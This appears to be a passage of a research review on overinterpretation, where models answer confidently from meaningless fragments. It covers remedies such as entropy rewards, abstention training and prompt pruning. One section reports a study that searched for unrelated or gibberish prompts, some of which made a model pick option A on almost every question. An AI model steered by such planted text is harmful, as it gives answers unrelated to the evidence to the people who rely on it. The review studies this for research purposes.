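Feng and colleagues took the networks they had already trained and ran input reduction on every training example. The beam search often found several fragments of the same minimum length, and they kept them all. They then trained the networks further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

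The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label on the full examples $x$. The second rewards uncertainty on the fragments $\tilde{x}$, measured by the entropy $H$. The constant $\lambda$ was 0.001 for the two text tasks and 0.0001 for questions about pictures. Training alternated between two batches of full examples and two batches of fragments.

The researchers then ran input reduction on the new networks and repeated their experiments with people. The table shows the results before and after the extra training. For SNLI, the last two columns are averages over the three classes.

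| Task | Network's accuracy on full text | Words per fragment | Human accuracy on fragments | Preferred fragment to random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.70 → 62.75 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 46.97 → 48.92 | 47.61 → 55.49 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and confidence on the fragment fell from 0.91 to 0.52. The fragment "dancing" became "two man dancing", which is a fair reason to see a contradiction because the description is of a man and a woman.

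Longer fragments are to be expected, because the predicted label changes more easily once a network has low confidence on short inputs. People also find longer fragments easier to use. The preference test is more informative because its random fragments matched the new ones in length. It suggests that the choice of words improved on SQuAD and SNLI, but hardly at all on VQA. Human accuracy on SNLI rose only slightly, and for neutral pairs it fell from 52.66 to 50.50 percent.

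As a control, Feng and colleagues trained networks to be uncertain on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths. This did not improve accuracy or make the fragments longer. Training on short inputs in general was therefore not enough, and it had to include the particular fragments on which the networks had been confident.

### Spotting broken text without reading better

Suppose a developer leaves a model with $C$ classes unchanged and puts a filter in front of it:

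$$f'(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} f(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like ordinary text} \\ 1/C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On ordinary text, $f'$ has the same accuracy as $f$. Input reduction applied to $f'$ would return longer and more readable fragments, because only those would pass the filter. But if the word "Broncos" in a complete question did not affect the prediction of $f$, it would not affect the prediction of $f'$ either. Something like this filter could, in principle, produce the improvements in the table.

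One example suggests that the new SQuAD network did more than check grammar. Before the extra training, the question "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" shrank to "Who the defeat the". Afterward, it shrank to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which is also ungrammatical but keeps the important words. Showing whether the network uses "Broncos" in the complete question would still require a test that swaps the team's name.

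Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested an indirect consequence. They measured how much a model uses a feature by the confidence it loses when an alteration $\sigma$ destroys that feature:

$$d = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_\sigma)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the full input. Rewarding uncertainty on altered inputs raises $d$, so they expected models to rely more on the features that people need, and therefore to do better on unfamiliar data. This need not happen, because the filter raises $d$ by lowering the second term without changing how the model treats $x$.

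They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD with the entropy reward for four alterations: deleting function words such as "the" and "of", deleting the question, shuffling the words in each sentence, and shuffling the sentences. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores for each alteration with and without the reward, along with people's scores.

| Input | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with entropy reward | People |
|---|---|---|---|
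| Unaltered | 91.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| No function words | 61.0 | 19.6 | 28.1 |
| No question | 11.3 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| Shuffled words | 29.3 | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| Shuffled sentences | 87.3 | 34.8 | 53.2 |

The comparison with people is a little unfair because people could leave an answer blank, while the models always had to pick one. But people still scored 53.2 when the sentences were out of order, so these passages contain a good deal of usable evidence, and training with the reward made RoBERTa ignore some of it.

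On other datasets, the models did not improve. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions and from 30.7 to 14.4 on SearchQA, and stayed within about two points on three others. RoBERTa also did not become more robust to misleading sentences. When Shinoda and colleagues rewarded uncertainty only on shuffled sentences, its F1 on Natural Questions fell to 17.5. It may have learned to treat any passage with an unfamiliar structure as a shuffled one. BERT never learned to detect shuffled sentences, and its scores on other datasets changed by at most about two points.

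BERT's results also show that training can make a model's probabilities nearly uniform without removing all the information in their ranking. Passages had up to 384 tokens, so the highest possible entropy for the start and end of an answer together was $2 \ln 384 \approx 11.9$. After training, BERT reached this value, to one decimal place, on texts without function words. Its most probable answer still had an F1 of 31.1, down from 54.2.

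The training also often failed to generalise to other kinds of incomplete input. For example, RoBERTa models trained to be uncertain when the question was missing remained confident when only the function words were missing. Longpre and colleagues also found losses when they penalised confidence on fragments. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the entropy reward does not generally teach a model to use better evidence.

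### An extra class for invalid inputs

Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" class to RoBERTa so that it could explicitly reject an input, and trained the model on examples produced by their nine methods of making text incoherent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with extra class | Invalid inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 85.44 | 97.10 |
| SNLI | 90.87 | 90.88 | 98.41 |
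| QQP | 90.70 | 90.08 | 95.24 |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 88.73 | 99.78 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 92.78 | 96.35 |

Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MNLI and 1.3 on SST-2, so their abstract's claim of robustness "without a drop in performance" is too generous. The loss may still be worthwhile for a system that often receives garbled text.

The alternatives were worse overall. Rejecting inputs when an ordinary model's confidence fell below a threshold caught only 29 to 58 percent of invalid inputs and lowered accuracy on MNLI to 83.40 percent. Combining such a threshold with the entropy reward caught 89 to 99 percent. Standard methods for making confidence match accuracy hardly helped. Focal loss, one of these methods, roughly halved the calibration error on MNLI, but the model still gave 80 percent of the sorted, reversed and shuffled examples their original or expected label, down from 82 percent.

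An "invalid" class works much like the filter. The model learns to recognise scrambled text, but nothing in the training discourages it from using a poor cue in a normal sentence. Gupta and colleagues report that training on one kind of incoherent text can help with others, so the model may learn something broader than the marks of a particular transformation, though what it learns is still about incoherent text.

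### Ensembles and missing pixels

In their image study, Carter and colleagues tried two remedies that require no examples of bad inputs. An ensemble averages the raw scores of several separately trained networks. Input dropout blanks each pixel with a probability of 0.2, both in training and in use. The table shows ResNet18's accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test images, on versions of them with damage such as noise and blur, and on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected in a similar way to the originals.

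| Version | Standard images | Damaged images | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.17 | 75.08 | 88.89 |
| With input dropout | 94.15 | 80.35 | 86.28 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.07 | 77.00 | 90.30 |

Both remedies also produced larger sufficient input subsets. Carter and colleagues suggest that dropout disrupts the spurious patterns, which is plausible for patterns made of many exact pixels. If dropout keeps each pixel with probability 0.8, a ten-pixel pattern survives intact with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, so a network that depends on it will often fail during training. A one-word cue in a text would survive with probability 0.8, so there is less reason to expect dropout to work against such cues.

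The gain on damaged images is weak evidence that the network had switched to more meaningful features, because training with blanked pixels already trains it on damaged images. On the new photographs, dropout lowered the accuracy of all three types of network, by 5.2 percentage points for VGG16. Some of that loss may come from blanking a fifth of the pixels at test time.

### Is a larger fragment a better one?

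Carter and colleagues counted larger subsets as less overinterpretation because people classified images better when they could see more pixels. But in that test, the larger sets contained the smaller ones plus more pixels from the same image, so people could only gain information. The result is therefore weak evidence that a network with larger subsets relies on more meaningful pixels than another network does.

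Temperature scaling shows that subset size can be misleading. It makes a confidence of 0.99 harder to reach, so the search must restore more pixels, even though the network still responds to the same ones. For ResNet18, the average subset grew from 2.53 to 3.54 percent of the image. For VGG16, it grew from 2.18 to 8.26 percent, but only 23 images still reached the threshold, down from 9,048. Carter and colleagues found that the larger subsets were still meaningless.

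Ensembles can have a similar effect. Suppose one text classifier gives a positive review a raw score of 6 whenever it contains "but", and another does the same for "and". Neither responds to any other word, and the logistic function turns their scores into confidence. At a threshold of 0.99, each classifier needs one word. The ensemble averages the scores:

| Visible words | Average score | Confidence |
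|---|---|---|
| but | 3 | 0.953 |
| and | 3 | 0.953 |
| but, and | 6 | 0.998 |

The ensemble needs both words, so its fragment is twice as long and just as meaningless. On complete texts, the ensemble differs from its members because it doesn't depend on a single cue. This may be why ensembles are more accurate, and Carter and colleagues give a similar explanation. But each cue is still poor evidence, even when the decision depends on several of them.

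Misclassified images provide a better argument for paying attention to subset size. Within each network, their subsets were consistently smaller than those of correctly classified images, on both standard and damaged images. The network was also less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally make their subsets larger, so overall confidence cannot explain the difference. Carter and colleagues take it as a sign that reliance on sparse patterns causes real errors. But subset size varied a good deal between classes, so mistakes may instead be more common in classes with small subsets. Comparing right and wrong predictions within each class would settle this.

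Size is an even poorer guide for text. "Superb" is good evidence despite being shorter than "but of the", which is no evidence at all. Sufficient subset training is designed to produce small fragments, because its goal is a short explanation. The tests in which people tried to answer from the fragments are a much better measure, but Carter and colleagues report no such test for their remedies.

### Whole-word masking

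Li and colleagues claim that two methods reduce overinterpretation in language models. The first, whole-word masking, masks all the pieces of a word together during pre-training. They argue that this leaves more readable text.

Their evidence is accuracy on one task, QNLI, for three models. They report neither the size of the fragments nor whether people could read them. XLNet scored 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87 with 15, 40 and 80 percent of the text masked, compared with 0.94, 0.92 and 0.91 for ordinary masking. Even high accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the same paper treats high accuracy under heavy masking as a symptom of the problem. Whole-word masking prevents remnants like "red" and "lin", but it can make the remaining text look better without changing how the model decides.

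The second method is ensembling, and the only evidence for it is one plot for MNLI. Li and colleagues say that ensembling enlarges the subsets because fragments rarely transfer between models. That was true for images, but the SNLI fragments from 2018 usually did transfer to a second network. If all the models in an ensemble respond to the same fragment, that fragment will still be sufficient after their predictions are averaged.

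### Changing the data

Carter and colleagues do not think their remedies can replace better training data. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, even a meaningless one.

Balancing removes this incentive. If a cue $w$ is equally common with every label, then

$$P(y \mid w) = P(y)$$

and the cue alone cannot improve a prediction. Niven and Kao did this for their argument test by adding mirrored examples. Of the remedies considered so far, this is the one that most directly changes what a model can gain from relying on in a complete text. It requires a reliable way to reverse the label while keeping the cues, which negation provided for arguments but which many tasks lack. Simply deleting suspicious examples can create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues warned.

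Carter and colleagues also mention training methods that penalise a network when its heatmap highlights the wrong regions. These methods aim to change which regions the network relies on, but people must first mark the right ones, and heatmaps only approximate what the network uses.

A model trained on balanced data might still not be cautious about fragments, because it would never have seen one in training. Balancing and the entropy reward therefore address different parts of the problem.

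### Training models to abstain

The classifiers in the older experiments usually had to pick a class, but a language model that answers in words can decline to answer, and developers now train models to do so. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, include factual questions whose target answer is "I don't know" when public information does not reliably establish the answer.

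The research closest to overinterpretation uses questions that lack a necessary piece of information. These questions are still ordinary text, so a filter for strange-looking inputs would not catch them. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes the comparison between answerable and unanswerable questions especially clean by deleting a single example from a solvable language puzzle, so the two versions are almost identical.

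Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained two open models that write out their reasoning. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first states whether the question is answerable and continues only if it is. Training rewards the model for answering complete questions correctly, abstaining on incomplete ones, and giving a final response that matches its stated judgment. The table compares the trained models, in percentages, with the original models, the original models prompted to check for missing information, and models trained with simpler reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome.

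| Model | Method | Reasoning identifies the gap | Abstains | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| | Prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| | Simpler training | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| | Prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| | Simpler training | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
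| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

The original models' reasoning identified the missing information about half the time, but they abstained on only about a fifth of the incomplete questions. Models therefore sometimes answer an incomplete question confidently even after identifying what is missing. Judge-Then-Solve nearly eliminated this failure but lowered scores on complete questions by four to five points.

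The reward for correctness does not train a model to be cautious in general. On a complete question, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns −1, so the model should guess even when its answer is uncertain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining, $c$, and states the level of risk in the prompt. If a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, the model would do best to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded $c$.

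Researchers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide whether to show its answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares this approach with reinforcement learning. A selector can hold back bad answers, but the model still bases its answers on the same evidence.

Training on incomplete questions may affect how models handle complete ones, though the evidence is limited. After the simpler training, Gu and colleagues gave both models 450 hard mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Unproductive hesitation in the reasoning fell by 40 percent for Qwen and 28 percent for DeepSeek. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 86.44 to 86.89 percent for Qwen (two more problems) and from 76.67 to 77.78 percent for DeepSeek (five more). The training clearly changed the style of the reasoning, but gains this small are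 weak grounds for concluding that the models had begun to use better evidence.

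## Do prompted large language models decide on fragments that people cannot read?

The classifiers in the older experiments each had one task and a fixed set of possible outputs. A large language model instead answers in free text, and its prompt may contain instructions, a few worked examples and a question. Researchers have shortened all of these parts, sometimes until the shortened text looked like gibberish.

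The meaning of such a result depends on which part of the prompt was shortened. A model that answers correctly despite garbled instructions may have taken everything it needed from the intact question. The 2018 reading model differs because it answered when only the word "did" remained of its question.

### When is part of a prompt sufficient?

A free-text answer can change its wording without changing its content, so researchers need a rule for when two answers count as the same. Write $M(x)$ for the model's answer to a prompt $x$, $z$ for a prompt made by deleting parts of $x$, and $\approx$ for the chosen rule. The shortened prompt is sufficient if

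$$M(z) \approx M(x)$$

Recent studies have required the two answers to contain the same logical formulas, have a similar meaning according to an automatic score, or begin with the same token. Other studies check only whether accuracy over many questions stays the same or rises.

People often reuse the same instructions and examples for many questions, so a shortened version should work for all of those questions. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) calls a set of worked examples sufficient for a set of questions if the model answers every question correctly with those examples in its prompt. The set of examples is also necessary if removing any of them makes at least one answer wrong. Because this definition requires correct answers rather than unchanged ones, it excludes fragments that lead the model to the same wrong answer as the full prompt.

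Confidence is harder to measure when researchers see only the text of an answer. They can run the prompt repeatedly and count how often the answer stays the same. If it is the same in all $n$ independent runs, then with 95 percent confidence the model gives that answer with a probability of at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten identical answers show, with 95% confidence, only that the model gives that answer with a probability of at least 0.74. Reaching the image study's threshold of 0.99 would take 299 identical answers. The temperature must also be above zero, because at zero a model always picks its most probable next token and will normally repeat an answer even when others are nearly as probable.

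### Cutting the worked examples

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* used delta debugging, a method from software engineering for finding the smallest input that still triggers a bug. The procedure splits a text into pieces, tries each piece alone, and then tries the text with each piece removed in turn. It keeps any shorter version that works and otherwise moves on to smaller pieces. It stops when it cannot remove any single remaining piece, and backward selection gives the same guarantee.

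The models had to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. The prompt included a 1,749-character worked example that broke two requests into numbered conditions, such as "C4: returns a new list", and joined the conditions in a formula. The researchers counted a shorter example as sufficient if the model still produced its original formulas for two test inputs, and did so again in a repeat run.

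| Model | Characters removed, temperature 0 (%) | Characters removed, temperature 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.5 | 72.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.8 | 78.4 |

The average was 65.3 percent. Llama-3.3-70B, at 87.3 percent, needed only 223 characters, or about 29 tokens. In the paper's printed example, mostly labels, conditions and formulas remain, which a programmer would probably recognise as a template. Across all runs, the procedure removed 72.6 percent of the notes on how the two requests relate, 50.6 percent of the formulas, 45.5 percent of the conditions and 42.6 percent of the request labels. The paper says that the "logical skeleton" survives, but the procedure removed about half of it.

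The researchers did not ask anyone to read the shortened examples. They also did not report a run without an example, so it is hard to know how much the last 29 tokens contributed. With only two test inputs, the search may have found text that happens to suit those two. Even on these inputs, only four of the six models reproduced their original output in all ten further runs at temperature zero.

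A damaged example can still work, which is not very surprising. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that giving the examples in a prompt random labels barely reduced accuracy on a range of tasks. Models seem to use the examples more for the answer format than for the connection between inputs and labels, and a few labels and symbols may be enough to convey a format.

Some of the shortened examples, however, were specific to one model. The researchers gave each model's version to the other five at temperature zero, for a total of 30 combinations. In 22 of them, the second model produced usable formulas, with an average accuracy of 78.1 percent. Counting the other eight as zero lowers the average to 57 percent. Gemma's version, at about 90 tokens, worked well on all five other models, while Qwen-2.5-32B's 63-token version worked on none. If the shortened text were just a concise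 statement of the task, other capable models should have been able to use it.

### Pruned prompts that work better

Deleting words can also improve a prompt. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, pruned worked examples into what they call "gibberish" and found higher accuracy on classification, multiple-choice and mathematics tasks. They also pruned instructions. InstructGPT solved 81.5 percent of the problems in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, when given a standard instruction to work through a problem step by step to be sure of the right answer. It solved 86.7 percent with the pruned version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer".

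That sentence is ungrammatical, but people can still understand it. Earlier research found a stranger prompt, an instruction for sorting news articles that begins "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory". Wang, Hu and Bing tested whether pruned versions of ordinary prompts could perform as well as prompts like this one, and in several tasks they did.

Their simplest search goes through the prompt from left to right and deletes a token if accuracy stays at or above about 96 percent of the best so far. When they ran a purely greedy version in random orders, it produced different prompts of varying quality, so no single set of tokens was essential. They chose prompts on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another, so the gains are unlikely to come merely from fitting the selection questions. The gains are averages, though, and a pruned prompt can raise accuracy while changing many individual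 answers. The test question also stays intact, so the input still contains the evidence needed to answer it.

Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, used three methods to shorten whole prompts by rewriting them. They tested the methods on 60 long, open-ended prompts written by language models, with an average length of 128 words. They measured length as the share of the original characters that remained, and similarity with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the new answer with that of the original.

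| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, length | Similarity | Qwen2.5-32B, length | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewriting at a time | 8% | 0.88 | 17% | 0.89 |
| Evolving many candidates | 4% | 0.89 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.89 |

Four percent of an average prompt is about five words. Such a short request can hardly contain all the details of the original, so a similarity of 0.89 must allow for substantial differences. Juston and colleagues give no score for answers to unrelated prompts, which would show how low the measure normally goes. Five well-chosen words may be perfectly clear to people, but the paper leaves studies with people to future work. A rewritten prompt can also contain words that were not in the original, so it is not a fragment in the sense used for classifiers.

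### Questions without grammar

In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt shortened the questions. A program labeled every word with its part of speech and deleted more classes of words at each level of shortening. Because the rule is fixed in advance, the choice of words cannot be tailored to a particular model or reveal the model's prediction.

They tested eight models on five benchmarks. The table shows some of the accuracy results. GSM8K consists of math word problems, BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC-Easy of multiple-choice science questions.

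| What the model receives | GPT-5.4, GSM8K | GPT-4o, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GSM8K | GPT-4o, BoolQ | GPT-5.4, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.8 | 89.8 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 90.5 |
| No function words, such as "the", "of" and "and" | 82.8 | 74.4 | 46.8 | 74.1 | 56.1 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 41.5 | 22.1 | 8.9 | 35.7 | 24.5 |
| Nouns and numbers | 18.9 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
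| The first 15 nouns and numbers | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

(The technical identifier that the paper lists for GPT-5.4 is dated August 2025 and names GPT-5, so the model may have been the older one.)

The models evidently needed much of the question. This does not contradict the results from input reduction, because a fixed filter may delete the words that preserve an answer. A small sufficient fragment could still exist for every question that the models got wrong here.

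Missing evidence alone does not explain the lowest scores. A model that guessed "yes" or "no" would get about half of the BoolQ questions right, but GPT-4o scored 5.7 percent with nouns and numbers. The scoring program must usually have found no answer in its response, which counts as wrong. GPT-4o may have objected that the question was unclear, which would be the opposite of overinterpretation, but the accuracy figures do not show whether it did. Adeyemi and colleagues also reduced the maximum answer length from 400 tokens to 20 as they removed more words. At the last level, answers averaged 19.8 tokens, so most of them reached the limit.

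Scoring problems affected complete questions too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.2 percent on unaltered GSM8K questions in this experiment but 97.1 percent in another part of the study, where the instructions asked for the answer on its own line.

One example shows why people should read the shortened questions. In a math problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. Adeyemi and colleagues shortened this problem with LLMLingua-2, a program that learns which words to drop. They mention the missing articles and prepositions, and note that models often fail on the result. But the compressed text, which includes "eats three breakfast bakes muffins", has also lost the number four. The sensible answer is now $26, but it would be marked wrong. A model that answers $18 must have got the four from somewhere else, perhaps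 by remembering the problem from its training data.

### Prompts about something else

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) left the questions intact and added instructions on an unrelated subject. A language model wrote 24 candidate prompts for each benchmark, and a filter rejected any that contained forbidden words, such as "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers kept the five that gave the target model the highest accuracy, had the language model write variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. They then used separate validation questions to choose a prompt and tested it on other questions.

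The best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K describes the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until one symbol is left. The model scored 92.0 percent with this prompt and 83.1 percent with a standard instruction to reason step by step.

The table compares such prompts with the best of seven standard instructions. The last three columns cover only GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions. For GPQA, the researchers also searched for prompts made mostly of strings such as "b9#yk-w3", with a few English words about how to answer.

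| Model | Standard, seven benchmarks | Unrelated, seven benchmarks | Standard, GPQA | Unrelated, GPQA | Gibberish, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84 | 42.74 | 36.67 | 32.22 | 29.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.91 | 37.70 | 40.00 | 31.85 | 29.26 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.40 | 57.77 | 34.44 | 33.33 | 35.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.07 | 73.24 | 41.11 | 54.44 | 55.19 |

The unrelated prompts helped the two larger models but not the two smaller ones. Qwen3.5-27B did as well with gibberish as with readable text. This is the most informative case because the other models scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA. For Llama and OLMo, the paper compares gibberish with ordinary-prompt scores that are lower than those the best standard instructions reached in its main results, which makes gibberish look better than it was.

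A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that every prompt tells the model how to present its final answer. Batorski and colleagues tested this instruction by itself only with Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, and the model scored near chance. The same test would be more useful with Qwen3.5-27B, which showed the large gains.

Many of the supposedly unrelated prompts are also more related to the task than they look. One describes six beams for a bridge, five of them cracked, too short or warped, and tells the model to place the one that fits. This is a fairly clear metaphor for choosing the right option. Another, meant to make models choose option A, says that only the first breath in a cave leaves a visible cloud. The researchers checked for a connection by comparing numerical representations of the prompts and the task descriptions. This comparison can show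 whether two texts share a subject, but it may miss a metaphor that a person would notice.

Meaning did matter when the goal was to make the model give a specific answer. On GPQA, readable prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.7 percent for gibberish. This part of the study is closest to overinterpretation, because the added text determines the answer regardless of the question. In the accuracy experiments, the question still contained the evidence, and the strange text changed only how the model approached it.

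The prompts often failed on tasks other than the ones they were found for. OLMo scored 89.7 percent on GSM8K with a prompt found for that benchmark and 14.2 percent with one found for medical questions. The medical questions are multiple-choice, so that prompt probably led OLMo to answer with a letter where GSM8K needs a number. But when the researchers searched for one prompt for all seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.26 percent, as high as with separate prompts.

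### How much context the next word needs

Language models produce text one token at a time, so researchers can also ask how much of the preceding text each prediction requires. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, define the minimal context length of a text $s$ with next token $t$ as the smallest number $\ell$ for which the last $\ell$ tokens are enough:

$$\mathrm{MCL}(s \mid t) = \min\{\ell : \text{the top prediction is } t \text{ and } p_1 - p_2 \geq 0.2\}$$

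Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens, given only those last $\ell$ tokens. The requirement is much looser than a threshold of 0.99. For example, a model meets it by giving the right token a probability of 0.35 and the second most likely token 0.15.

Researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on news, stories, encyclopedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 percent of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. They included only cases where the model confidently predicted the right token from the full text, so the figure leaves out the hardest predictions.

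A stricter definition requires the model's whole distribution over next tokens to be close to the one it gives for the full text. With a loose limit on the difference, a short context was still often sufficient. With a tighter limit, many more predictions needed a large part of the text, and predictions for some of the shorter texts needed nearly all of it.

These fragments are sufficient, but they are not meaningless. The last 96 tokens of a report are a readable paragraph, and a person could often guess the next word from them too. The result makes it less surprising that models can do without most of a long prompt. Vakilian and colleagues tried no context shorter than 32 tokens, so the result does not cover fragments of two or three words.

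### Meaningless patterns or a reconstructed question?

A model that answers correctly from a damaged text may be responding to a pattern unrelated to the meaning, or it may be working out what the text said. Language is redundant, and a model trained on far more text than any person has read may be better at filling in gaps. In that case, the fragment contains real evidence, and people fail to understand it only because they are worse at reconstructing the missing text.

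The two explanations predict different levels of confidence. Suppose several complete texts $x$ could have produced the fragment $z$. A reader who reconstructs the text properly should give an answer $y$ the probability

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_x P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x)$$

which is the average over the possible originals, weighted by how likely each one is. In the compressed duck problem, suppose the reader realises that a number is missing and thinks Janet might use two, three, four, five or six eggs for her muffins, all equally likely. The answer $18 then has a probability of one in five. A model that gives it with 95 percent confidence is overconfident, remembers the problem or has picked up some other cue.

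There is good evidence that models can reconstruct damaged text. *Language Re-generation* (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to restore sentences whose structure had been disrupted. The models recovered much of the grammatical structure even when they did not get the exact wording. But a model that can restore text when trained to do so may not do it when asked a question. In the *CAVEWOMAN* experiment, GPT-5.4's answers became 18 tokens longer on average when function words were removed from its questions. The model may have used the extra tokens to work out what the questions meant, but the increase in length is not enough to establish that.

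Comparing models with people requires giving both the same damaged text and scoring them the same way. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), fluent speakers and language models receive the same expressions with their four parts in the wrong order, and each must restore the original exactly. The speakers cannot look anything up, and they also report their confidence. Even equal scores would not mean that people and models work in the same way. *Word Form Matters* (2025) studied words with scrambled letters and concluded that models rely mainly on the form of the word, whereas people rely more on the surrounding text when a word is badly scrambled.

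Changing the fragment would reveal more than asking the model to reconstruct the question, because a model can invent a fitting question after choosing its answer, as the options-only tests showed. If Janet's 16 eggs are changed to 20 in the shortened problem, a model that reconstructs the question should answer $26, while one that has memorized the original will still answer $18. Deleting a necessary number would then test whether the model's confidence drops when several original questions are possible.

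Gibberish that was never derived from an original text leaves a model nothing to reconstruct, so Qwen3.5-27B's results on GPQA are evidence against reconstruction as a complete explanation of how strange prompts work. Reconstruction is more plausible for shortened examples and questions without function words, because they keep much of their meaning and the models did worse as more of it was lost.

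### Has anyone run the full test?

No study of a current model appears to have tested all three claims in the definition of overinterpretation on the same fragments. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* searched for sufficient fragments and tested them on other models, but not on people. Wang, Hu and Bing tested their pruned prompts on new questions, but did not shorten the questions. Adeyemi and colleagues shortened the questions, but did not search for sufficient fragments or show the shortened questions to people. The 2020 study by Longpre and colleagues is still closer to a full test than any of these, but it tested the older models DrQA, BERT and XLNet.

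A full test could start with newly written questions, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. Backward selection on a 60-word question would take 1,830 runs if each trial were run once, which is practical for a few hundred questions. The researchers could then run only the final fragment about 300 times to check the model's confidence, and compare the result with those for an empty question and for random words. Other models, and people who had practised on similar fragments, would try to answer from the same words.
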